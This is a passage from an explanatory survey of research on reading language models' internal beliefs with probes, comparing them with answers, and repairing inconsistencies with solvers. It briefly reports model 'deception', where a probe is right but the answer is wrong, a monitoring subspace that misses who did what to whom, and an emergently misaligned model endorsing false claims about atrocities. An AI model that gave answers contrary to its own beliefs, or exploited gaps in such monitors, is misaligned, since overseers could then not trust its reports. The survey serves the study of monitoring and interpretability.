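The biggest limitation for the story about John, Mary and the apple is that nothing changes in these passages. The probes pair words that belong together, but in the story "John" and "apple" belong together in one sentence and not in a later one. Feng and colleagues leave such changes to future work. Better probes may not be enough. In the experiments with boxes, Tang and colleagues found that Llama-3.1-70B, like the smaller CodeLlama, gathers information about a box's contents only after the question has named the box. If this is right, there is no earlier belief for a probe to find. A probe could read the state after the question, but its reading would depend on much the same computation as the answer, so the two would be likely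 to share mistakes.

A probe can also miss a belief because it reads the wrong part of the activations. *A Bag of Concepts?* (Dawlah, McMillin and colleagues, 2026) tested whether probes can identify who did what to whom, such as whether a doctor treated a nurse or the nurse treated the doctor, in Qwen3.6-27B and two versions of Gemma 3. Simple probes on the full activations were almost always right. The researchers then restricted the probes to the "verbalizable workspace", a small subspace that other researchers had proposed for monitoring because its contents translate easily into words. These probes did worse than probes restricted to a random subspace of the same size. A monitor that reads only this workspace could therefore detect "doctor", "nurse" and "treat" but miss who treated whom.

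### Disagreements about the world

For questions about the world, probes have often been slightly more accurate than answers, and some researchers concluded that models "lie" or know better than they say. In *Cognitive Dissonance*, Liu, Casper and colleagues (2023) examined the disagreements one by one. They used two early models, GPT2-XL and GPT-J, and three datasets: yes-or-no questions from web searches (BoolQ), science exam questions (SciQ) and true or false claims (CREAK). In one example, the model answered "yes" to "Is Sting a police officer?", while the probe's output was "no".

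They compared the probability that the model gave to each answer with the probability from the probe, and sorted the disagreements into three types:

- Confabulation: the model gives a wrong answer confidently, while the probe is uncertain.
- "Deception": both are confident, and the probe is right while the answer is wrong. Liu and colleagues keep this word from earlier work but don't claim that the models intend to deceive.
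- Heterogeneity: the probe does better on some questions and the answers do better on others.

In most disagreements, either the probe or the answer was uncertain. Confident contradictions were rare on BoolQ and SciQ, and the probe was the one in error nearly as often as the answer. Only CREAK had a substantial number of "deception" cases, but the probe also made many errors there.

These are the accuracies for GPT-J:

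| | BoolQ | SciQ | CREAK |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers | 61.8% | 84.1% | 50.4% |
| Probe | 62.5% | 88.6% | 71.0% |
| Both combined | 62.7% | 90.5% | 71.3% |

The gap on BoolQ is only 0.7 points. If the probe and the answers disagreed on 20% of those questions, the probe would be right in 52% of the disagreements, by the formula at the start of this section. On CREAK the probe is much more accurate than the answers, but the answers are no better than chance. Liu and colleagues think a better prompt could have changed the pattern considerably, especially on CREAK.

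Instead of picking a winner, they also averaged the two probabilities:

combined probability = λ × probe's probability + (1 − λ) × answer's probability

The weight λ, which sets the balance between the model's answer and the probe, was chosen using 500 questions with known answers. With equal weights, the more confident side decides. If the model gives "yes" a probability of 0.55 and the probe gives it 0.10, the average is 0.33, so the combined answer is "no". The combination beat both the probe and the answers in four of the six pairings of model and dataset. The largest gain was on SciQ, where each evidently contained information that the other lacked.

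The comparison also favours the probe, which learns from labelled examples while the model answers without any. When Liu and colleagues fine-tuned GPT2-XL on correct answers, it was 6.9 points more accurate than the probe on SciQ and 4.0 points on CREAK, though the probe stayed 1.7 points ahead on BoolQ. Some of what looks like hidden knowledge may therefore come from the probe's extra training.

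*Revealing economic facts* (2025) reports that simple linear models, trained on a language model's activations and a few dozen known values, often estimated economic statistics better than the language model did in text. The advantage was greatest for less common statistics, and it held for models with 1 to 70 billion parameters, including one that reasons at length before answering. The linear models could also give better estimates of a statistic when they had been trained only on labelled values of other statistics.

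### Do activations reveal errors that the output doesn't?

A probe can also predict from the model's activations (also called hidden states) whether an answer is correct. It can warn that the answer may be wrong, but it doesn't supply another one. Such a probe is useful if it catches errors that a developer couldn't find more easily from the output, for example from the probabilities the model gives to its own words. Several studies from 2026 have compared the two methods, nearly all on questions about the world, and most found that activations add little.

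The probe and the output largely contain the same information. Carmichael (2026), in *Architecture Determines Observability of Transformers*, found that controlling for the model's confidence in its output removed an average of 60.3% of the probe's signal across 14 models. How much was left depended on the model's architecture and training.

In *Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses*, Li, Ma and Wang (2026) built the strongest output-based error detector they could from the text of the question and answer, the model's probabilities, and the agreement between repeated answers. They then added the model's activations. They measured detection with AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen wrong answer gets a higher error score than a randomly chosen right one. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect detection scores 1. In one task, the models had to name the catalogue code of a cyberattack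 technique or software weakness, and an answer counted as an error if it contained a code that doesn't exist. The other task was a multiple-choice cybersecurity test.

| Model and task | Output only | Activations only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, codes | 0.9889 | 0.9438 | 0.9905 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, codes | 0.9712 | 0.9148 | 0.9752 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, multiple choice | 0.8198 | 0.8292 | 0.8487 |
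| Llama-3.1-8B, multiple choice | 0.7465 | 0.7916 | 0.8061 |

On the codes, the activations perform well alone, but adding them to the output helps very little, partly because the output leaves little room for improvement. For Qwen, a detector that saw only the code already scored 0.9826. The activations add more on multiple choice, but their gain fell from 0.060 to 0.039 when Li, Ma and Wang used Llama's full response as the output instead of just the chosen option. A weak baseline can therefore make a probe seem more useful than it is.

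The question alone may also show whether a model is likely to get it wrong. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (Kazei, 2026) compared probes with predictors that used only features of the question, such as its words and topic. On Qwen3-1.7B, the probe was 2.4 percentage points better at predicting whether the answer would be correct, but 2.5 points worse on obscure facts from before the model's training cutoff. Its largest advantage, 7.4 points, was in predicting whether the model would refuse to answer or give a wrong answer.

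Llama 3.2 3B was a clear exception, with a lead of 21 to 25 points on two standard sets of factual questions. Most of the signal also carried over when Kazei trained the probe on one set of questions and tested it on another. Kazei notes that Llama 3's developers trained it to refuse questions it tended to answer confidently but incorrectly. Kazei found no similar step in the reports on Qwen3 and Gemma. Such training might give a model a more general internal signal of whether it knows something.

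If a model had private knowledge of its own errors, its activations should predict them better than another model's activations do. Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues, in *Masked by Consensus*, trained classifiers on both kinds of activations and found that the model's own gave no advantage on standard tests. They suspect this is because different models tend to get the same questions right, which would hide any private knowledge. Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?*, argue that activations mainly reflect whether the model is recalling knowledge, not whether the answer is true. One class of errors produces activations that largely overlap with those for correct answers, so standard detectors miss it.

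Most of these experiments used fairly small models, and the exceptions are large enough to matter. Still, for ordinary factual mistakes, a probe that disagrees with an answer rarely provides independent evidence. These findings don't conflict with the results for propositional probes under a misleading instruction, because in that case the passage contained the correct facts and the model had encoded them correctly. If a model never learned a fact, its activations contain nothing correct for a probe to find.

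### When a model plays a role

A model that is role-playing may give false answers even though it has learned the facts. In *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026) had Llama 3.3 70B speak as historical figures. A model playing Darwin, for example, should accept that a "luminiferous aether" carries light. The researchers put a truth probe's scores on a scale where 0 is the average for false statements and 1 is the average for true ones.

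After fine-tuning on answers written in the character of a historical figure, the model identified itself as that figure 98% of the time. But the probe's scores for falsehoods that the figure would have believed rose by only 0.05. When the researchers wrote such a claim into the model's reply and then challenged it, the model defended the claim just 14% of the time. If the model, answering as Darwin, states that the aether exists and the probe scores that claim as false, the probe is right about physics, although the answer is right as a portrayal.

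Other kinds of training changed the beliefs too. A more thorough method trains a model on a written description of a character and on the character's reflections about itself. It raised the scores by 0.12, and the model defended the claims 62% of the time. Sturgeon and colleagues also tested a version of the model with emergent misalignment, a broad tendency to give harmful answers. Its scores for false statements that denied or endorsed historical atrocities rose by 0.28, and it defended 56% of the false claims tested.

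The more training shifts a model's beliefs towards its false answers, the less a comparison of the two can reveal. A model that has come to represent a falsehood as true will give a false answer that agrees with its belief. The probes may also be measuring something slightly different from belief, such as how likely a statement is to appear in text, so the small shift in their readings under role-play doesn't prove that the model's beliefs stayed the same.

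## Can the beliefs be used to correct the answers?

When a belief contradicts an answer, the model's other beliefs can help to decide which of the two is wrong. If a model answers that a swallow is a fish, but also believes that swallows have wings and no scales, most of its beliefs conflict with the answer. In BeliefBank, Kassner and colleagues correct answers automatically with a program that flips the truth values of the beliefs that clash most with the rest, taking the strength of each belief into account. Since BeliefBank's beliefs are the model's stored answers, flipping a belief also changes the answer.

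### Choosing which belief to flip

BeliefBank treats correction as a weighted MaxSAT (maximum satisfiability) problem. Such a problem is a list of weighted statements about true-or-false variables, and its solution is the set of truth values that gives the broken statements the smallest total weight. In BeliefBank, the statements are the constraints and the model's own answers. Breaking a constraint adds its weight to the total, and flipping an answer adds that answer's strength.

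Suppose a model answers that a swallow is a bird (strength 0.9) and that a swallow is a fish (strength 0.7). Two constraints, each with a weight of 1.0, rule this out: "if X is a bird, X is not a fish" and "if X is a fish, X is not a bird". There are four possible outcomes:

| Bird | Fish | Cost of flipped answers | Cost of broken constraints | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| true | true | 0 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
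| true | false | 0.7 | 0 | 0.7 |
| false | true | 0.9 | 0 | 0.9 |
| false | false | 1.6 | 0 | 1.6 |

The second row is the cheapest, so the solver flips "a swallow is a fish", the weaker of the two beliefs.

With the strengths swapped, so that "fish" has 0.9 and "bird" has 0.7, a solver given only these two beliefs would flip "bird", the wrong one. The result changes if the model also believes, with strength 0.8, that a swallow has no scales, and a constraint with weight 0.8 links being a fish to having scales. Keeping "fish" then carries a penalty of at least 1.5: 0.7 for flipping "bird", plus 0.8 for either breaking the new constraint or flipping the belief about scales. Flipping "fish" satisfies both constraints and carries a penalty of only 0.9, so the solver flips it even though it is the strongest of the three beliefs.

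These weights are invented, but the real solver made a similar choice about pine. The model believed that a pine is both a plant and a vertebrate. Flipping "plant" would have contradicted other beliefs, such as that a pine is a tree, so the solver flipped "vertebrate". Kassner and colleagues also rescaled the model's confidence and tuned the constraint weights on 1,072 facts about seven other entities. These settings determine how readily the solver flips the model's beliefs.

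### Reminding the model of earlier answers

BeliefBank's second mechanism changes the question instead of the stored answer. When asked whether a swallow has gills, the model wrongly answered "yes", but it correctly answered "no" when the question included its own earlier answer that swallows are not fish. The system adds three stored beliefs about the same animal or plant to each new question, chosen at random or by relevance. The most relevant beliefs are those that would clash most with a "yes" or a "no".

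Kassner and colleagues tested both mechanisms on Macaw, a version of T5 fine-tuned on about 400,000 questions and answers, without training it further. They used 2,612 constraints and 12,525 simple facts about 85 animals and plants, and asked the system the questions in ten batches.

They measured accuracy with F1, which combines precision (the share of propositions believed true that are true) and recall (the share of true propositions that the system believes):

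F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Macaw's recall was about 98%, but its precision was only about 54%, which gives an F1 of about 70%. It said "yes" far too often, even to "a poodle is a bathroom". Consistency here is 1 − τ, the share of applicable constraints that the beliefs satisfy. These are the results after the last batch:

| System | F1 | Consistency |
|---|---|---|
| Model alone | 69.3% | 72.5% |
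| Random reminders | 77.8% | 72.3% |
| Relevant reminders | 79.5% | 81.0% |
| Solver | 85.8% | 96.0% |
| Relevant reminders and solver | 86.6% | 97.0% |

Random reminders made the answers more accurate but not more consistent. The solver improved both accuracy and consistency, and adding reminders to it helped only slightly. The solver's F1 rose from 72.3% after the first batch to 85.8% after the last, as there were more stored beliefs to compare. In a small extra test, a person corrected about six bad beliefs after the first batch. This raised the final F1 and consistency by two points each, beyond the effect of the corrected beliefs themselves.

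The test probably makes the solver look better than it is. People labelled only the facts that no other fact implied, and the team derived the other labels from the same constraints that the solver enforces. If an animal is an exception to a rule, its label may be wrong, and a solver that made the same mistake would be marked correct.

### Constraints from a second model

BeliefBank needs constraints that people have collected in advance, which limits it to topics they have covered. *Enhancing Self-Consistency and Performance of Pre-Trained Language Models through Natural Language Inference* (Mitchell, Noh and colleagues, 2022) describes ConCoRD, a system that gets its constraints from a second model trained to judge whether one sentence entails or contradicts another. The question-answering model proposes one or more answers to each question, with a probability for each. ConCoRD turns each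 answer into a statement, and the second model checks pairs of statements for entailment or contradiction.

In one example, a model's top answer is "Tbilisi" both for the capital of Georgia and for the capital of Afghanistan. ConCoRD scores each combination of answers by multiplying two kinds of numbers. An answer with probability p contributes p/(1 − p), and a broken relation that the inference model holds with probability q contributes 1 − q. Suppose the probabilities are 0.9 for Tbilisi and 0.1 for Atlanta as the capital of Georgia, and 0.6 for Tbilisi and 0.4 for Kabul as the capital of Afghanistan. If the inference model is 90% sure that Tbilisi can't be both capitals, the scores are:

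- Tbilisi for both: 9 × 1.5 × 0.1 = 1.35
- Tbilisi for Georgia, Kabul for Afghanistan: 9 × 0.67 = 6.0
- Atlanta for Georgia, Tbilisi for Afghanistan: 0.11 × 1.5 = 0.17
- Atlanta for Georgia, Kabul for Afghanistan: 0.11 × 0.67 = 0.07

The second combination scores highest, which corrects the answer about Afghanistan. Taking logarithms turns the products into sums, so a MaxSAT solver can search for the best combination across many questions at once. Another setting, tuned on separate questions, controls how much weight the system gives each of the two models.

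Mitchell and colleagues tested ConCoRD on the BeliefBank facts with two sizes of Macaw:

| Model | Measure | Alone | With collected constraints | With ConCoRD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Macaw-Large | F1 | 83.1% | 86.2% | 91.4% |
| Macaw-Large | Consistency | 83.5% | 93.4% | 92.0% |
| Macaw-3B | F1 | 85.5% | 90.5% | 93.1% |
| Macaw-3B | Consistency | 87.1% | 93.6% | 94.7% |

The inferred constraints led to more accurate answers than the collected ones did. Mitchell and colleagues suggest that detecting and filtering relations may work better here than rigidly following fixed rules. The uncorrected Macaw-Large scores much higher in this table than in the BeliefBank paper, so the two papers' results are not directly comparable.

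ConCoRD can choose only among the answers the first model proposes. On questions about images, it raised the accuracy of one model, LXMERT, from 65.6% to 70.6%. Choosing the right answer whenever it was among LXMERT's top two answers would have given 82.4%.

### Constraints from the model itself

REFLEX gets both the constraints and the beliefs from the model. *Language Models with Rationality* (Kassner, Tafjord and colleagues, 2023) applied it to multiple-choice questions. REFLEX turns each option into a statement, has the model generate further statements that would together imply it, and then has the model judge whether each of these is true and whether the implication holds. It repeats this for the new statements, up to a fixed depth. This produces a belief graph, a network of statements and the rules that link them, with more than 350 statements per question on average. The graph also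 includes the negation of each statement, with a rule that exactly one of the pair should be true.

In one question about what happens when someone heats ice, the correct option is that it will leave a puddle. The model didn't believe this option, even though it believed that heating ice melts it, that melting results in a puddle, and that these two statements imply the option. The repair with the lowest penalty was to flip the option to true, which corrected the answer.

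The underlying model was Entailer, an 11-billion-parameter version of T5. REFLEX made its beliefs much more consistent but hardly changed its accuracy:

| Dataset | Questions | Consistency | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| EntailmentBank | 339 | 87.0% → 96.1% | 79.4% → 79.9% |
| OBQA | 500 | 88.2% → 95.9% | 74.0% → 75.0% |
| QuaRTz | 784 | 85.7% → 96.6% | 80.2% → 80.0% |

Accuracy changed by about two questions on EntailmentBank, five on OBQA and two on QuaRTz. One likely reason for the contrast with BeliefBank and ConCoRD is that those systems use information from outside the model, either collected facts about animals and plants or a second model's judgements, while REFLEX only reorganises one model's existing beliefs. Macaw's errors on the BeliefBank facts were also unusually easy to repair because most were "yes" answers to absurd statements.

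### When correction fails

A solver can't tell whether a confident belief is true. In the swallow example, if the model had no belief about scales, "fish" at 0.9 would outweigh "bird" at 0.7. REFLEX made this kind of mistake on a question about fresh water. The model correctly rejected the claim that river deltas can always provide fresh water. But it strongly believed that a delta is a kind of reservoir and that a reservoir can always provide fresh water, so the solver flipped the correct belief.

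Kassner and colleagues examined 50 questions that REFLEX got wrong. In about 30%, false beliefs remained because the model was too confident in them or the evidence against them was too weak. In about another 30%, the graph lacked a needed rule. For example, REFLEX concluded that a person cannot survive losing a lung, because the graph did not include the fact that people have two. False rules caused about 10% of the errors. One such rule combined "some people don't mind not moving for an hour" with "breathing is a kind of movement" to conclude that some people don't mind not breathing for an hour.

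Several weak constraints can also combine to override a correct belief. In BeliefBank, the model correctly believed that a rat is not a cat, but the solver flipped this belief. The dataset contains weak rules that infer an animal from its features, such as "if X has a tail, X is a dog, or a cat, or…". Without them, a solver could satisfy most constraints by making every belief false. But rats have tails and catch mice, and several of these weak rules together outweighed the correct belief and the rule that supported it. ConCoRD adjusts for a related problem, in which a few false implications outweigh a belief whose other implications are all true.

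Reminders can also spread errors. When the system reminded the model of its earlier wrong answer that a poodle is not a mammal, the model stopped believing that a poodle is a dog.

BeliefBank, ConCoRD and REFLEX can correct the whole system's answer, but they leave the language model unchanged, so anyone who asks the model the same question directly will get the old answer. In REFLEX, the final belief graph accurately explains how the system chose its answer, but it doesn't show how the language model computed its original one. A corrected answer can't be tested against the corrected beliefs, because the solver has already made them agree. A developer who wants to look for disagreements needs to keep the original answers.

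### Training the corrections into the model

Calanzone, Teso and Vergari (2025), in *Logically Consistent Language Models via Neuro-Symbolic Integration*, train the model to satisfy the constraints instead of running a solver after each batch of answers. They point out that a solver can ensure consistency within one run, but not between separate runs on the same facts. Their loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model's beliefs satisfy a constraint. Suppose a model gives "a daffodil is a flower" a probability of 0.9 and "a daffodil is mortal" a probability of 0.4. It breaks the constraint "if a daffodil is a flower, it is mortal" with probability 0.9 × 0.6 = 0.54 and satisfies it with probability 0.46, so the loss is about 0.78.

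Training could reduce this loss by lowering the probability the model assigns to a daffodil being a flower. Calanzone and colleagues guard against this in some versions by adding the known truth value of the "if" part to the constraint.

After training with the constraints on facts about seven entities, Macaw-Large had an F1 of 96% and a consistency of 99% on the 85 entities in BeliefBank. ConCoRD scored 91% on both measures. Ordinary training on the same facts gave an F1 of only 3%, because the model learned to call nearly everything false. With 75% of a larger set of training facts, however, ordinary training had an F1 of 97%, slightly better than the 95% with the constraints. The constraints are therefore most useful when labels are scarce.

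Training a model on one kind of constraint can make it worse at satisfying another. When Calanzone and colleagues trained Llama 2 7B only on implications, it satisfied 99% of the applicable ones, but it gave a statement and its negation opposite truth values only 1% of the time, down from 34% before training. Training on both kinds of constraint raised this to 82%, though F1 was 75% instead of 98%. They also warn that training on incorrect rules can make a model less consistent and less fluent.

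A different approach needs no labelled facts at all. Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, search for a set of labels that fit together, then fine-tune the model on them. They score a set of labels as follows:

score = α × mutual predictability − number of inconsistencies

Mutual predictability is high when the pre-trained model gives each label a high probability after seeing all the other labelled examples. The number α sets the balance between the two terms. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions, Llama 3.1 70B reached 90.9% accuracy after training on the labels it had produced this way, close to the 92.0% it reached with correct labels.

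Logical consistency contributed little to this result directly. The only rule for TruthfulQA was that two different answers can't both be true, and removing it made the results only moderately worse. The rule was essential on a task that compared pairs of chatbot replies, because without it the search almost always gave every example the same label. Wen and colleagues conclude that mutual predictability accounts for most of the method's success. *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) gives a theoretical account of such methods, in which coherence favors labels that are jointly probable under the pre-trained model. Favoring these labels helps only if the model already has the relevant concept. When Wen and colleagues defined the better of two poems as the one that mentioned the sun, their method did no better than guessing.

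### Consistency in newer models

Newer models still contradict themselves, particularly when a question contains negations. In *Controlled Reformulation Testing for Logical Consistency in Large Language Models*, Gu and Chen (2026) asked 350 logic questions in five versions each and counted a model as consistent on a question only if it answered all five versions correctly. GPT-5.4-mini got 98.9% of the original questions right but was consistent on only 60.3%. GPT-5.4 was consistent on 86.6%, and o4-mini, an older model built for reasoning, on 96.9%.

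More reasoning raised GPT-5.4-mini's score to 85.4%, but GPT-5.4's stayed at 86.6%. GPT-5.4 improved from 50% to 94% on questions with several negations, but a drop from 92% to 20% on questions about "all" and "some" offset that gain. All 119 of its "cannot be determined" answers to the "all" and "some" questions were wrong.

A system like REFLEX relies heavily on comparing statements with their negations, so it matters if the model handles negation poorly. Removing the rules that link statements to their negations lowered REFLEX's consistency from 96.1% to 90.4%, more than removing any other type of rule. *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?* (2026) reports that eight models, including GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 5, changed their answers in only 28.9% to 62.6% of cases when the prompt was negated.

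Solvers can still make fairly recent models much more consistent. Salla, Amancherla and Saravanan (2026), in *Quantifying Cross-Query Contradictions in Multi-Query LLM Reasoning*, gave models a set of premises, such as the rules for scheduling meetings, and several related questions. The model had to label each queried statement as entailed, contradicted or unknown. After each answer, the system translated it into logic, and a solver checked it against the premises and the earlier answers. If they conflicted, the solver identified a small group of incompatible statements and the model proposed a revision, preferably one that left earlier answers alone. These are the results for DeepSeek-R1:

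| Method | Accuracy | Question sets without a contradiction | Relative time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answers | 80% | 56% | 1.00 |
| Reasoning before each answer | 84% | 60% | 1.16 |
| Majority vote over 20 attempts | 86% | 63% | 2.75 |
| Solver check, conflicting answers become "unknown" | 82% | 88% | 1.30 |
| Solver check and repair | 85% | 94% | 1.55 |

Repair was much better than voting at removing contradictions. It was almost as accurate and took much less time. A second set of results for DeepSeek-R1 in the same paper starts from a lower accuracy, 68%, but has a similar gain in consistency, from 62% to 97%.

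Unlike REFLEX, this solver checks answers against the premises, so it can catch some false answers that are consistent with each other. But someone first has to express the premises in logic, and a solver given both the premises and the question in logic could work out the answer without the model. The translation of the model's answers was correct in about 93% of the cases that Salla and colleagues checked by hand.

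Models are less reliable when they have to decide for themselves what to revise. Park, Lim and Choi (2026), in *Do Language Models Rethink After Retraction?*, told ten open-weight models to choose the candidate with priority or, if nobody had priority, the one with the highest score. All the models chose correctly. The researchers then withdrew the priority. When another candidate had the highest score, the models correctly switched 93.1% of the time. When the original candidate had the highest score, and so was still the right choice, they kept their answer only 46.7% of the time. Brief reasoning raised this to 74.5%, and on a version of the bAbI stories it raised accuracy from 64.5% to 79.8% when the answer should have stayed the same. Instructions to review the remaining evidence raised accuracy in such cases by only 3.2 points on average across four datasets.

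The largest model in these tests had 32 billion parameters, so stronger ones may do better. But if a model changes a justified answer to "unknown" during a repair, the solver in Salla and colleagues' system would miss the mistake, because the new answer doesn't conflict with anything.

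## Do the answers depend on the reported beliefs?

A model's answers can match its reported beliefs without depending on them. In the breakpoint transformer, the classifier that reports beliefs and the decoder that writes answers work separately from the same encoder's output. After John gives Mary the apple, the classifier may return "true" for "Mary has the apple" and the decoder may write "Mary" only because both use the same encoding of the story. Changing the classifier's output would not change the decoder's answer.

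An answer depends on a belief if changing the belief changes the answer accordingly. If it doesn't, correcting the belief won't correct the answer, and a correct belief doesn't explain why the answer was right. But if answers depended completely on the beliefs, they would always follow from them, even when the beliefs were wrong, so comparing the two would reveal no errors. A developer would have to check the beliefs against the text instead.

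### Information and use

A network's activations can contain information that the network never uses. In *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, Chalmers separates two things that philosophers look for when they ask what an internal state represents. The first is information, where the state correlates with something, as certain neurons in the visual system fire when an edge is in view. The second is use, where the state influences later processing and behaviour in a way that suits what it represents. Probes measure only information, so to get evidence of use, researchers have to change the state and check how later processing and behaviour respond.

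A probe can succeed even when the model has contributed little. Barenholtz (2026), in *World Properties without World Models*, repeated four published probing experiments with static word vectors in place of a model's activations. A static vector is a list of numbers for a word, based on the words it tends to appear with, and it is the same in every sentence. Simple probes predicted 50% to 59% of the variation in places' coordinates from the average vector of the words in each place's name. Probes did considerably better with language models' activations, but much of that lead disappeared when Barenholtz used vectors for specific Wikipedia articles. Similarly, Liu's decoder for bAbI stories worked just as well on the initial numbers for each word.

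Herrmann and Levinstein propose four requirements for calling something inside a language model a belief:

- Accuracy: it is mostly right on subjects where the model should know the facts.
- Coherence: it respects logic or probability, and rewording a sentence doesn't change it.
- Uniformity: the same way of reading it works across different subjects.
- Use: the model tends to rely on it, in the way one would expect of a belief, when it produces text.

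A representation can meet each of these criteria to a greater or lesser degree. There is weak evidence that current models fall short on uniformity, because the direction in the activations that separates true from false statements about cities seems to differ between affirmative and negative sentences.

It is difficult to test whether a model uses a belief because the belief's effect depends on the model's goal. The test is easy for grammar. If researchers edit a model's representation of "people" from plural to singular, the next word should change from "are" to "is". But a model with the goal of informing will act differently on a true belief than one with the goal of deceiving. Herrmann and Levinstein therefore suggest testing cases where the goal is clear, such as choosing between an umbrella, a newspaper and an apple to keep dry in the rain. If researchers push the model's representation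 of "umbrellas help keep people dry" towards false and it then picks the newspaper, it was probably using that belief.

### Changing a belief and watching the answer

For the apple story, an intervention test would work like this:

1. Record the answer to "Who has the apple?" and the beliefs at the last breakpoint.
2. Inside the model, change "Mary has the apple" to false and "John has the apple" to true, but leave the story as it is.
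3. Ask again, and see whether the answer changes from "Mary" to "John".
4. Repeat the test with a random change of the same size, and with questions that the edited beliefs shouldn't affect.

If the answer becomes "John" and the controls stay the same, the answer depends on the belief. If it becomes something unrelated, the edit has probably damaged the model. An answer that stays "Mary" is weaker evidence than a change to "John", because the model may not use the belief, or it may have another copy of the information that the edit missed. A decoder that also reads the numbers for the story's own words would have such a copy.

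Edits of this kind have worked in several settings. Chalmers describes a network trained on Othello. When researchers edited its activations so that a probe's reading of one square changed from black to white, the network made moves that suited a white tile there. Another team edited a language model to place the Eiffel Tower in Rome, and the model then advised flying to Rome to see the tower. But it didn't complete "Rome has a tower called" with "the Eiffel Tower". So an edited belief may affect a model's answers to some questions but not to closely related ones.

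Li, Nye and Andreas (2021), in *Implicit Representations of Meaning in Neural Language Models*, ran an intervention test on T5 and BART, another transformer with an encoder and a decoder. Each text describes beakers of coloured liquid and then gives instructions to drain, pour or mix them, and the model has to write the next instruction. A simple probe on the encoder's activations gave a beaker's final contents correctly about 75% of the time, compared with 63% for assuming that nothing had changed. The probe got every beaker right in at most 14% of texts.

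Most of the information about a beaker was in the numbers for the words that first described it, so Li and colleagues edited those numbers. They wrote pairs of texts that began with the same description but ended differently, with one emptying the first beaker and the other emptying the second. Because the encoder reads in both directions, its numbers for the second beaker's description differ between the two texts, even though the words are identical. The researchers took the numbers from the first text and replaced those for the second beaker's description with the matching numbers from the second text.

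No real text produced this mixture, but it should represent both beakers as empty. A decoder that uses the information should then avoid instructions to drain, pour or mix the contents of either one. These are the shares of instructions that were possible with both beakers empty:

| Beakers represented as empty | BART | T5 |
|---|---|---|
| First only (unedited) | 20.4% | 37.9% |
| Second only (unedited) | 16.1% | 29.1% |
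| Both (edited) | 57.7% | 75.4% |

Even with the unedited numbers, only 87% to 96% of the models' instructions were possible given the one empty beaker.

This is good evidence that the models' output depends on the part of the encoding that contains the beliefs. It is weaker evidence that the output depends on the beliefs the probe reads, because the edit replaced everything in that part of the encoding, including any information the probe doesn't use. Li and colleagues also leave open whether the models' mistakes come from errors in their internal state, which a developer investigating a wrong answer would want to know.

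### Beliefs and moves in a grid

The belief-action gap, which Okcu and colleagues measured in 200 runs of gpt-oss-20b on a small grid, is the expected value that the model gives up by not making the best move under its estimated beliefs. It is one part of a larger quantity, the expected regret, which compares the chosen move with the best move in each possible state:

expected regret = belief-action gap + value of knowing the exact state

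In the earlier example, the agent moves up although its beliefs give moving right an 80% chance of reaching the key and moving up only 20%. Its expected regret of 0.8 is the sum of the belief-action gap, 0.6, and the value of knowing the exact state, 0.2. The second term is 0.2 because moving right, the better action, would still fail 20% of the time.

Splitting the regret in this way shows what changed when the model could reason before it moved:

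| Average over all decisions | Before reasoning | After reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Expected regret | 0.681 | 0.582 |
| Belief-action gap | 0.467 | 0.268 |
| Value of knowing the exact state | 0.214 | 0.314 |
| Uncertainty of the decoded beliefs (entropy) | 1.494 | 2.085 |

The gap fell by 43%, although the decoded beliefs became less sharp. The probes' accuracy at decoding the model's exact position fell from 34.8% to 13.1% on grid states they hadn't trained on. Okcu and colleagues conclude that reasoning can make actions fit beliefs better without giving the model a more precise estimate of its state.

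Part of the drop may come from the blurring itself. If the agent in the example gave each possibility a 50% chance, moving right and moving up would have the same expected value, and the gap would be zero whichever it chose. Expected regret doesn't shrink in this way, and it fell by only 15%. For the states the probes hadn't seen, it hardly changed (from 0.700 to 0.670).

Another weakness is that the estimates of how much the model values each state predicted fewer than half of its moves. In a separate test on a grid with four rooms, the method behind these estimates was 45.4% accurate when the researchers fitted it to the model's moves but 96.0% accurate when they fitted it to the best moves. The activations evidently contained almost all the information needed to choose well, and it is fairly clear that the model didn't fully use it.

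The researchers also asked the model about the grid at points during its reasoning. Its preferred move changed 682 times, but at least one of six reported beliefs changed from right to wrong or the reverse in only 14 of these cases. In 66 of the 161 switches from a best move to a worse one, all six reports stayed correct. The model could see the whole grid, so it may have had few false beliefs to correct, but these switches usually weren't caused by an error that the reports could reveal. The reports came from separate queries, so they may include information the model didn't use in its original decision.

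Editing the reasoning text had a large effect on the model's moves. In one experiment, Okcu and colleagues combined the prompt from one decision with part of the reasoning from another that had led to a different move. The model gave the other decision's move an average probability of 0.60 to 0.67, and its original move for the prompt at most 0.17. In another experiment, they added a sentence saying that the model's second choice was correct. The model switched to that move every time if its eventual move had a probability below 0.7, and 62.5% of the time if the probability was at least 0.95. A neutral sentence changed the preferred move in only 9.6% of cases.

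Editing the activations gave much less control. The researchers chose a 12-token stretch near the end of the reasoning, where a probe could measure fairly well how decided the model was. Adding a direction associated with a particular move produced that move 3.6% of the time, no more often than adding a random direction of the same size. Replacing the activations for all 12 tokens with those from another decision produced that decision's move at most 20.8% of the time.

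The added sentence recommended a move, and the activation edits targeted the choice of move, so none of these edits changed only a belief about the grid. The experiments show that the model's moves depend heavily on its written reasoning, but they don't test whether a move would change if the model came to believe falsely, for example, that the cell on its right was a wall. Researchers could test this by writing that false statement into the reasoning and comparing its effect with that of a false statement about an irrelevant cell.

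Written beliefs have an advantage here because the model rereads them before it answers. Some agents act from their written beliefs alone. Other models still have access to the original text and may rely on that instead.

### Correct beliefs that the answers ignore

When role-playing, a model can give answers that use information its own report rules out. In *The Curse of Knowledge in Role-Playing Language Models* (Zhang, 2026), a model plays a character who doesn't understand Spanish and overhears two mechanics say in Spanish that a mirror is in the warehouse. When a companion asks what the mechanics said, the character often mentions the mirror or the warehouse, even though only the model should understand the sentence.

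Zhang measured this by giving each of 480 scenes a twin that differed only in the hidden fact. If the mirror in the warehouse becomes a different object in a different place, a reply that depends on the fact should change with it. The score is:

net use = share of replies that mention the scene's own fact − share that mention the twin's fact

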